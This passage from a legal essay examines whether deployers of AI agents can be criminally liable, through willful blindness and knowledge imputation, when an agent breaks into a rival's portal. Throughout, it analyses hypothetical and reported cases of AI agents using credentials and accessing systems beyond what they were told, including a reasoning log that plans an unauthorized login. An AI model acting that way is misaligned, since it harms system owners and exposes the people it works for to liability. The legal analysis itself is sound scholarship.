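Krook also describes an Australian approach, "systems intentionality", which treats a company's policies and procedures as evidence of its state of mind. In *Productivity Partners* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that a college had acted unconscionably under consumer law by dropping safeguards from its enrollment process despite knowing that recruiters might sign up unsuitable students. The case is civil, but the college's conduct resembles that of a company that knows what its agents tend to do and removes the checks on them. Krook suggests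 that a developer with poor testing and a poor safety culture could be reckless on this reasoning, though he accepts that legislatures would have to change the law first.

### Reasoning that nobody reads

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and the software can store it. Suppose the wholesaler's log, which nobody opens, contains a note that the portal's terms allow only approved dealers, followed by a plan to use the saved password anyway because the prices are due on Friday.

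If a human employee had written that note, the company would probably know what it said. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on acting for others, covers this in § 5.03. Courts impute to the principal, the person for whom an agent acts, facts that the agent knows or has reason to know and that are material to the agent's duties. It doesn't matter whether the agent passed them on. (There are exceptions, such as when the agent is working against the principal.)

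But an "agent" in agency law is a person. Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency*, an AI system can't be an agent in this sense, because agency requires consent, fiduciary duties and a shared understanding between two legal persons. Imputation depends on those duties, since a principal can normally expect an agent to report what matters. A comment in the *Restatement* therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the wholesaler doesn't know what is in the unread log, just as it wouldn't know what is in an unopened filing cabinet.

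If the wholesaler pays an outside firm to watch the agent and the firm sees the break-in, a court can impute the firm's knowledge to the wholesaler. If the wholesaler instead uses a second AI model as the reviewer, and the model flags the break-in in a file that nobody opens, there is no knowledge to impute. This difference is odd, because one purpose of imputation is to discourage businesses from isolating themselves from what those who act for them find out, and that purpose applies equally to both arrangements.

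The unread log still helps to prove willful blindness, because it shows that a minute's reading would have revealed the facts. Perrier's formula would go further and treat the company as knowing what a quick search would find. But the log doesn't show what the owner believed, and agents can be wrong about what a site permits. If an agent writes that an action "may be prohibited" during half its tasks, even a diligent reader would learn little from any one note.

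Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks the law should impute more to companies. In a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs, he warned that because the law identifies corporate misconduct with employee misconduct, automation "will increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability". In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he bases a remedy on the extended-mind thesis in philosophy, which holds that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists its thinking, even outside the brain. The standard example is a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook for addresses as other people rely on memory. Diamantis would likewise treat algorithms as part of a company's mind when they are integral to how it thinks.

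The thesis is less helpful for the log than it first appears, because the man with the notebook consults it constantly and trusts its contents, whereas the wholesaler never looks at the log. The thesis fits better if the relevant part of the company's mind is the agent, which used the information about the portal when it decided how to get the prices.

Diamantis's later "Labor Model" doesn't depend on a theory of mind. According to the NYU Journal of Law & Business, it would treat an algorithm as an employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. Supporters can answer the objection that software has no mental states by pointing out that the law attributes knowledge to companies, which have no mental states either. This answer is incomplete, because the law attributes to a company what some person knew, and here no person knew anything.

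The Labor Model would also be strict. The careful wholesaler, which banned logins to rivals' sites and sampled the logs every week, would count as knowing of the break-in as soon as its agent did it. This seems unfair, though American companies can already be held liable for crimes their employees commit on the job, even crimes the company forbade. A stronger objection is that the model makes willful blindness almost irrelevant for companies, since a company that reads all its logs and one that deletes them would count as knowing the same facts. The model would also do nothing about an owner who runs the business in his own name, because there is no separate company to which the agent's knowledge could be attributed.

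Mukherjee and Chang would treat only human beings as possible wrongdoers and use the AI system as evidence about them. Their "Operational Agency" framework treats the system's goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of how much care they took. They then use a graph of causes and effects to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. For example, a reward function that favors getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, while a goal such as maximizing user engagement "at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence.

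The first part seems sound, and it also applies to the wholesaler, whose instruction and deadline are the closest thing to a reward function that a deployer writes. But Mukherjee and Chang rely on *Bank of New England* as precedent for pooling intent as well as knowledge, although the jury instructions the First Circuit upheld in that case pooled only knowledge.

The second part bears directly on the unread log. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if a system's own records identify a risk, its developer has constructive knowledge of it, just as a drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable when its own trials predicted it. Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence but not for a crime that requires actual knowledge. They would also count what a model has learned in training. This goes too far, because a large language model is trained on much of the public internet, so its developer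 would have constructive knowledge of nearly every published risk. They leave the limits to future courts.

### The programmer's state of mind

Singapore's courts faced a similar problem in a contract dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, which traded on it using software designed by a man named Boonen. He had programmed a fallback price for times when the exchange had too few orders to set a normal one. The software would then offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market price. In April 2017, Quoine neglected to update some of its systems, and the exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's software then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

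Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that when a program following fixed rules makes a contract, the relevant state of mind is the programmer's. It asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he set the price that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The court found neither. Boonen had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine lost.

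The court's reasoning about foresight applies beyond trading software. The programmer need not foresee the exact error. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", the judges wrote, so knowing the type of mistake is enough if the programmer designed the software to exploit it. This makes knowledge easier to prove than under *Tiffany*, which required knowledge of particular listings, though the exploitation requirement narrows the gap.

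Second, the knowledge of "the programmer or the person running the algorithm" counts from the programming until the contract forms. Someone who learns of the mistake partway through and lets the software continue, intending to profit, can't rely on their earlier innocence. A wholesaler who reads about a break-in on Tuesday and leaves the agent running is in much the same position. In a criminal case, the prosecutor would probably look for a new decision by the wholesaler, but under the reasoning in *Quoine* a decision not to stop the software may be enough.

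The third point is that the court treated willful blindness, which it also called "Nelsonian knowledge", as actual knowledge.

It is harder to say whose knowledge counts when the software learned its behavior. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* distinguishes deterministic programs from learning systems. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and each step traces back to a programmer's decision, while a learning system's output may vary. Commenting on the trial decision, the law firm Kingsley Napley said the case would have been much harder if a programmer had not set the price limits in advance, or if a whole team had written the software. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

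The important question is whether a person made the choice that led to the harm, not whether the model's output varies. A developer can remove most of the randomness from a language model, so that it gives nearly the same answer every time, without anyone having decided what that answer should be. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin, but no engineer chose that the wholesaler's agent should use a rival's password, so the developer's programmers are the wrong people to ask. The closest equivalent to Boonen's price is the wholesaler's own instruction, together with the file of passwords. Adapted to this case, the court's question is whether the wholesaler, when it wrote the instruction, knew that only an unauthorized login could satisfy it, and meant to benefit. The answer is yes for a wholesaler who demands one rival's dealer prices by Friday, and no for one who sends the agent to hundreds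 of public sites.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance took this to show that any human trader would have seen the mistake at once, and he would have let Quoine undo the trades. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human present when both sides had chosen to trade without one. Lord Mance's approach is attractive if the only consequence is that someone gives back a windfall. In criminal law, it would treat every deployer who would have been shocked to read its agent's log as having known what the log contained.

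Courts may still be able to identify a robot's governing mind. SCL (2020), a British society for technology law, quotes the UK Supreme Court's remark that judges are used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". No UK court had needed to do so when SCL published its article in December 2020.

### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook examines what happens when an AI agent hires people through online labor platforms to help carry out a crime. Some of them may not know that they are helping with a crime. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The law treated the husband as the murderer and the wife as his innocent agent. This approach assigns responsibility to the person further up the chain who knew about the crime, so it works only if such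 a person exists.

Krook considers five scenarios and four kinds of actor.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent turns a lawful instruction into a crime | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| The user asks for a crime | Liable | Not liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
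| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents work together | Depends on intent | Not liable | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

By Krook's count, someone is clearly liable in 1 of the 20 outcomes, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in 10, and nobody is liable in 9. He concludes that the law has a serious gap. But five of those nine outcomes concern the AI agent, which no court could convict anyway. In the 15 that concern people and companies, the figures are 1, 10 and 4, so liability in most of them depends on knowledge, intent or negligence.

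The first row is the closest to the wholesaler's case. Krook's user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and is later shocked to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The user is not liable because they suspected nothing. Krook notes that hired people with a "don't ask questions" approach might be guilty through willful ignorance, but he doesn't apply this reasoning to the user. A user who suspected the scheme and turned off the agent's reports should move from "not liable" to "depends on knowledge".

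Krook proposes making users strictly liable for commonly known risks, regardless of what they knew, by analogy with the English rule on keepers of dangerous animals. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. He admits that the animal rule depends partly on what the keeper knew about the animal, so a user whose agent had never misbehaved might still escape liability.

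### Passing responsibility along the chain

The developer, the deployer and the user (the person who types in the task) usually each know something the others don't. Suppose the wholesaler's owner set up the agent and gave it the password file, and a purchasing clerk asked it for dealer prices. The developer knows from testing how often its model uses passwords it wasn't told to use, but it has never seen this file. The owner knows what is in the file but not what the clerk asked for. The clerk knows the prices are confidential but not that the agent has a password. Each can truthfully say someone else was better placed to foresee the break-in.

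The collective-knowledge rule closes part of this gap, since the owner and the clerk work for the same company. It doesn't cover what the developer knows, because it counts only the knowledge of a company's own employees. A business that splits information between two departments therefore gets less protection than one that splits it between itself and a supplier. The best substitute is a contract that requires the company and the developer to report incidents to each other, because each then knows what the other has reported.

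The same problem arises in war crimes law. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, describes a "problem of many hands" among the programmers, companies, commanders and politicians who shape an AI system. He reports that most scholars would keep responsibility with the "human behind the machine", but this could be the developer, deployer or operator. In one of Coco's scenarios, a general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants before but deploys it in a city, where it destroys a school. Proving what the general knew is comparatively easy, because the person who chose to use the weapon had received information about its failures.

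Krook notes that if a user deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards, the developer may also claim that the bypass, rather than the model, caused the harm. He would allow that defense only when the bypass was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could benefit from weak safeguards. A deployer who merely picks a permissive setting that the developer offers hasn't bypassed any safeguards, so the developer's better argument is that it warned the deployer.

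### When a warning becomes the deployer's knowledge

Publishing a warning is not enough by itself. Quoine's website had a risk disclosure statement with a clause that let it cancel trades made at aberrant prices, and Quoine argued that its users had agreed to this. The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed, because Quoine had not alerted users to the new term and the document looked like only a summary of risks. The ruling concerned contract terms, and the test for a guilty mind is stricter, because a deployer can be bound by terms it never read without knowing what they say.

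In *Bank of New England*, by contrast, the warnings had reached the people who needed them. The bank had sent a memo on multiple transactions to every branch manager and head teller, and an auditor had discussed the subject with both head tellers. The First Circuit thought this showed "ample knowledge".

For an AI deployer, much depends on how the warning arrived and who received it.

| How the developer's warning arrived | What it shows about the deployer |
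| --- | --- |
| In a safety report on the developer's website | Little, unless someone at the deployer read it |
| In an email to the employee who administers the agent | Knowledge, in an American court, if the employee read it; perhaps not in an English one |
| On a screen that the owner had to click through | Evidence of knowledge, though many people click without reading |
| In the name of the setting, such as "danger-full-access" | Awareness of some danger, but not of which one |
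| In an incident report about the deployer's own agent | Strong evidence of knowledge, if someone responsible opened it |

The warning's content matters as much as its delivery. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives the wholesaler only general knowledge, well short of a belief that its agent will probably enter a particular portal. A warning that the agent may use any password it can find is more useful to a prosecutor, because the owner then needs to know only one more fact, that a rival's password is in the file. An owner who knows both may still say he never connected them, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe him.

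An owner who receives the warning and doesn't open it is harder to classify. If he ignores all email from software companies, he is careless. If he reads the release notes and the invoices but sets up a filter that deletes anything with "security" in the subject line, he has taken a deliberate step to avoid information. A prosecutor would then only need to show that he already believed the break-in was very likely.

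## How much knowledge different statutes require

If the prosecutor proves that the owner filtered out the warnings and believed a break-in was very likely, a court may treat him as having known about it. Whether that is enough to convict him depends on the offense. The main federal intrusion offense requires intent, a stricter standard than knowledge. The federal law on false billing expressly treats deliberate ignorance as sufficient, and some newer proposals would make a company liable regardless of what it knew.

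### Intentional access under § 1030

The offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, § 1030, differ in which mental states they require for which elements. The table shows those closest to the wholesaler's case, with the maximum prison term for a first offense. The maximums shown for (a)(5)(A) and (B) apply only if there is a harm such as losses of at least $5,000. Otherwise, the maximum is one year.

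| Subsection | Mental state for the entry | Mental state for what follows | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentionally accesses without authorization | None | 1 year, or 5 if for commercial advantage |
| (a)(4), fraud | Knowingly accesses without authorization | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A), sending harmful code or commands | No entry needed; knowingly causes the transmission | Intentionally causes damage | 10 years |
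| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentionally accesses without authorization | Recklessly causes damage | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C), other damage | Intentionally accesses without authorization | None | 1 year |

The U.S. Code defines damage as an impairment to "the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. An agent that logs in and copies a price list leaves the portal as it was, so (a)(5) applies only if the agent also causes damage, for example by sending so many requests that the portal crashes for two days and the rival loses $20,000.

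A wholesaler that meant the agent to enter without permission is guilty under (a)(5)(C) even if it did not foresee the crash, and under (a)(5)(B) if it saw a serious risk of one. The careless wholesaler from the recklessness example, which thought there was a one in three chance the agent would use the rival's password, is guilty under neither, because both offenses require it to have accessed the portal intentionally.

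Commentators sometimes overlook this requirement. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, quote (a)(5)(B) in full but argue that a company could be liable for running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some internet access. Running a model that way may well be reckless, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company intentionally accessed someone else's computer.

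The two precedents cited don't fill the gap, because both defendants acted intentionally. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche meant to send the remote software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car, though the damage was unintended. The other precedent is the prosecution of Robert Tappan Morris, who also meant to gain access to computers.

### Morris's worm

In 1988 Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was. The program got in through flaws in two common pieces of software, through trusted links between machines, and by guessing passwords. To avoid slowing the machines down, it checked whether a computer already held a copy. Morris worried that programmers would defeat the check by making their computers falsely answer yes, so he had the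 program copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was often enough to crash or freeze computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to stop other people from using their computers. The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the offense had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access only, so the court concluded that the intent requirement applied only to the access. Morris was therefore guilty even though he had tried to avoid the damage.

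*Morris* is a useful precedent for prosecutors because the program spread without further instructions and Morris did not pick out each machine. It suggests that a wholesaler that launches 5,000 price checks could intentionally access a computer it did not know about. But Morris wrote the password guesser himself, whereas the wholesaler asked for prices and the agent chose the method. The appeal concerned only whether the intent requirement extended to the damage and what counted as unauthorized access, so the judges had no reason to consider a defendant who launched a program without meaning it to break in anywhere.

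### Whether willful blindness can supply intent

No court seems to have decided whether willful blindness can satisfy the word "intentionally" in § 1030. The history of the word helps the defense. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state in (a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally", while keeping "knowingly" in (a)(4). The Senate report, which the Second Circuit quoted in *Morris*, said the change would focus prosecutions on people with "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization". The change would have much less effect if willful blindness satisfied both words.

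But the senators were worried about people who accidentally got into someone else's files, and they wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. None of those words describes Reed, who thought it 70% likely that his agent was in a rival's portal and who had set the logs to be deleted automatically before anyone read them.

Whether willful blindness is enough may depend on what the deployer avoided learning. Suppose the owner tells the agent to log in to the rival's portal with the former salesman's password, and refuses to read the portal's terms. He plainly intends the login, but has avoided learning that he lacks permission. Lack of permission is a circumstance, and under the Model Penal Code even purpose requires only awareness, belief or hope that a circumstance exists. Treating his willful blindness as awareness of that fact would be a modest step.

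Reed has avoided learning whether a login is happening at all. A prosecutor would have to argue first that avoiding the truth counts as knowing it, and then that this knowledge counts as intent, because the law has traditionally held that people intend what they know is practically certain to follow. Each step has some support, but together they treat a 70% suspicion as an intention. Federal courts resist a similar argument in conspiracy cases, where willful blindness can show that a defendant knew of a group's unlawful aims but not that he intended to join the group.

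The prosecutor would do better to argue that Reed intended the login. He wanted prices that were available only inside the portal, he believed the agent was probably getting them there, and he let it continue. A jury can infer intent from these facts without any special rule, and the deleted logs would help persuade it.

Charging (a)(4) instead would still require proof of intent. The access need only be knowing, but the defendant must also intend to defraud. An agent that enters a dealer's password is pretending to be that dealer, and Reed would have to intend that pretense.

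### Who accesses a computer when an agent logs in

Under § 1030, a court also has to decide whether the wholesaler accessed the portal at all. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), *Amazon v. Perplexity* was the first case in which a federal appeals court considered how the statute applies to AI agents.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize such tools. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025,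 and in March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4, 2026. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court reasoned that § 1030 punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

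At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a wire report on Stockopedia. The digital rights group EFF, which had submitted a brief on access, notes that the court did not need to answer, because the Assistant is not a person under the statute.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. That decision settled only the temporary order, and the panel had sent the rest of the case back to the trial judge.

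The ruling helps developers whose products work like Comet but hurts the wholesaler. If the agent is a tool and its user does the accessing, then the wholesaler accessed the rival's portal and can't defend itself by saying the agent did. Perplexity's users at least had their own Amazon accounts. In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) blog post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. The court noted only that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

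A person can access a computer without intending to, for example by mistyping an address. The court considered only access, not the statute's other requirements, so its ruling does not make the wholesaler's intent easier to prove.

The court also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left tort claims open. Its reasoning depended on where the software ran. Many agents now run on the developer's computers, and in those cases a court might decide that the developer did the accessing. It would be strange if the wholesaler's guilt depended on which company owned the computer running the browser.

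Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes a test that avoids this problem, based on whose errand the agent was running. If it was the user's, the agent would presumptively have the user's access rights, and the intent would have to be the user's too. The wholesaler has no right to enter the portal, so its agent would have none either. The test sensibly identifies whose state of mind matters, but it doesn't show what that person intended, because someone who sends an agent on an errand may not intend every step it takes.

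### Vague instructions and an order to prosecute

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory for companies, considers three situations under § 1030. If a user directs the agent to hack, the agent is an instrument and the user is guilty in the ordinary way. If the agent breaks in and neither its developer nor its operator anticipated it, a prosecutor will struggle to prove intent. The harder case is a user who gives a broad or vague goal to an agent with known hacking abilities. The advisory suggests that courts may ask whether the break-in was "sufficiently foreseeable" to satisfy the statute, and that willful blindness could matter if a company deliberately avoided asking how its agents reach their goals.

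That puts too much weight on foreseeability, which is a test for negligence, when § 1030(a)(2) requires intent. The second suggestion is closer to the law, but a company that never asks how its agents work has avoided only general knowledge. Under the reasoning in *Tiffany*, a prosecutor should have to show that the company suspected a particular kind of unlawful entry and avoided learning about it.

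The firm published the advisory on July 30, 2026, and cited the order against Perplexity as a sign that courts might focus on the companies that develop and deploy agents. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order five days later.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud statutes against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", including by employing AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later unlawful use.

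A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but can't change the elements of a crime that Congress wrote. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The word "illegally" in the order presupposes that someone has already committed an offense. The order does make prosecutors more likely to charge borderline cases, which makes it more likely that a court will have to decide whether willful blindness can supply intent.

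### California and the United Kingdom

California's computer crime law, Penal Code § 502, mostly uses "knowingly". One of its offenses covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". That wording fits deployers well, since the wholesaler caused the access even if it did not access the computer itself. A court that treats willful blindness as knowledge could convict Reed without also having to treat knowledge as intent. The careless wholesaler would probably not be convicted, because a one in three chance is not a high probability and he had not avoided learning anything.

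Amazon also sued Perplexity under § 502 and lost on the same ground. McCarthy points out that the California law is broader, but the Ninth Circuit wrote that the question was still who was "accessing or causing the access", and found that this was the user. Again, the ruling protects the maker of the tool but suggests that whoever set it to work is responsible for the access.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Reed could argue that he never intended to secure that access. But the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, program or data, so a wholesaler that sends out 5,000 tasks intending some of them to break in can't defend itself by saying that it had no particular portal in mind.

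Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, says the law may not cover people who recklessly release a system that does harm. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act narrows this possible gap only slightly. It punishes unauthorized acts by someone who is reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know the act is unauthorized. As in § 1030(a)(5)(B), recklessness about the harm is enough only if the person also has a guilty state of mind about the intrusion.

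Criminalizing reckless release would close the gap, but it might deter useful work. Security researchers, for example, build and test programs that they usually know could escape. A sensible offense would need the other parts of the recklessness test as well as awareness of the risk, so that a jury could acquit a researcher who took a justified risk with proper precautions.

### A statute that names deliberate ignorance

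The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of whether the information is true, and reckless disregard of whether it is true. It requires no proof of specific intent to defraud.

Suppose the wholesaler also sells to a veterans' hospital, under a contract that promises the government the lowest price it gives any customer. Its agent prepares the invoices. The sales manager suspects that the agent is ignoring discounts to other customers and switches off the report that would show this. If the invoices overstate the price, the wholesaler is liable under the text of the False Claims Act, and a court doesn't need to extend "knowledge" by analogy. Kennedy's objection in *Jewell* would not apply,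 because Congress itself included deliberate ignorance in the statute.

The Supreme Court interpreted the False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly" in *SuperValu* (2023). Medicare and Medicaid generally limited what pharmacies could charge for a drug to their "usual and customary" price. Whistleblowers alleged that two chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had reported their higher retail prices although many customers paid discounted ones. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that an objectively reasonable reading supported them, whatever they had believed at the time. The Court unanimously rejected that defense because knowledge under the Act depends on what defendants actually thought.

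Justice Thomas described deliberate ignorance as covering defendants who are "aware of a substantial risk that their statements are false" and intentionally avoid confirming it. A substantial risk is less than the high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. The careless wholesaler's one-in-three suspicion would probably qualify if he suspected that an invoice was false. Even if he didn't avoid confirming it, submitting the invoice despite that risk would be reckless disregard.

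This makes willful blindness much less important in cases about government money. The Act doesn't help the rival, because it covers claims on the government and the rival lost its own confidential prices. The Act also doesn't treat every error by an agent as a knowing one. A manager who checks a fair sample of invoices, finds nothing wrong and misses a rare fault has not been reckless.

### Barring the excuse that the agent acted alone

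California Civil Code § 1714.46, which took effect on January 1, 2026, limits the defenses available to anyone sued after developing, modifying or using AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still present other defenses, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

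The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had won with such a defense. Its best illustration was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

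TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text preserves evidence about causation and foreseeability, which addresses that concern but leaves the statute with little effect. The wholesaler can't argue that the agent broke in by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, so a jury may hear much the same defense. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

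More importantly, the section does not remove the need to prove a mental state. According to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. If the rival sues for negligence, it has to show that the wholesaler was careless, and many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. If the claim requires knowledge, the rival has to prove knowledge. The statute also applies only to civil suits, so it does not help prosecutors.

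### Failing to prevent harm

Several writers would change the offense so that it doesn't require proof of what the deployer knew. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) builds on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organization commits an offense if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organization proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures. An AI agent is not a person, so section 199 doesn't apply if software alone produces a false statement.

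Slabe's version replaces the associated person with software. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe calls this "in substance" a negligence offense that puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the evidence.

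He prefers it to Diamantis's idea of treating algorithms as employees, partly because a company's safeguards would then make no difference to its guilt. A prosecutor would also have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which is expensive to investigate.

Slabe's proposed offense would reverse the incentive to stay ignorant. A company that keeps no logs may be harder to convict under § 1030, but under the proposed offense it would have trouble proving that it took care, because logs, tests and monitoring are the natural evidence of precautions.

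There are serious objections, though. Conviction carries a stigma, and many lawyers think the state should have to prove everything that justifies it. The threshold is also hard to define. Slabe would not require the agent's conduct to match any existing crime, but a statute would then have to specify which harms count, since an agent that wins customers by finding better prices also causes its rivals losses. "Reasonable precautions" could become paperwork that companies buy from consultants.

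As drafted, the offense also wouldn't cover the wholesaler, which deployed the agent but didn't develop it. Extending it to every deployer would require small businesses to prove that their controls are adequate, though they can't change those controls in some products. The UK avoided that problem by limiting section 199 to large organizations.

### Objective standards and strict liability

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI, because current AI systems don't have intentions as humans do. They would hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. In copyright, for example, a company that had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement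 would have a defense, and courts would not have to compare each output with each original.

Their argument works best for civil law, where courts already use such standards. In a criminal trial, the presumption about foreseeable consequences would conflict with *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). The Supreme Court held in that case that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because jurors might think the defendant had to disprove intent.

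Ayres and Balkin also argue that mental-state requirements protect human liberty, which AI programs don't exercise. That is true of the programs, but the deployer is a person who can go to prison. The jury has evidence about Reed's state of mind. Under a purely objective standard, Reed and someone who innocently overlooked the same risk would be equally liable.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff need only prove that the system caused the harm. Slabe describes a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals, so that developers pay for the damage no matter how careful they were. Such a rule removes any advantage in not knowing about break-ins and gives developers a financial reason to find out about them, because they pay for every one.

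Strict liability would also make careful companies pay. Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's proposal as a way to compensate victims, but he opposes strict liability in criminal law because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. He adds that transporting nuclear waste serves one narrow purpose, whereas AI has many beneficial uses that the rule might deter. A small wholesaler might be unable to pay a large judgment, so strict liability for deployers would probably need compulsory insurance to work.

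### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed some of these ideas, but none was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced, called for transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. Slabe thinks these requirements would help but notes that reporting rules can't mark conduct as wrongful. The rules would help a willful blindness case mainly by providing evidence, since a company that had to report an incident would find it hard to deny knowing of it.

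Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in the fall of 2026, senators from both parties pushed to impose civil and criminal liability on both the makers and the users of advanced AI models for misuse of these systems. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

Including users would reach the wholesaler, but a criminal provision that did not specify a mental state would leave the required one largely unsettled. When a criminal statute is silent, federal courts usually read in some mental state, often knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal. If Congress wants to punish reckless deployers, it will have to say so and apply the word "recklessly" to the unauthorized entry as well as the damage. The objection is that most people now using agents have seen at least one warning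 about them, so a carelessly drafted provision could turn ordinary use into a federal crime.

### Three wholesalers under each law

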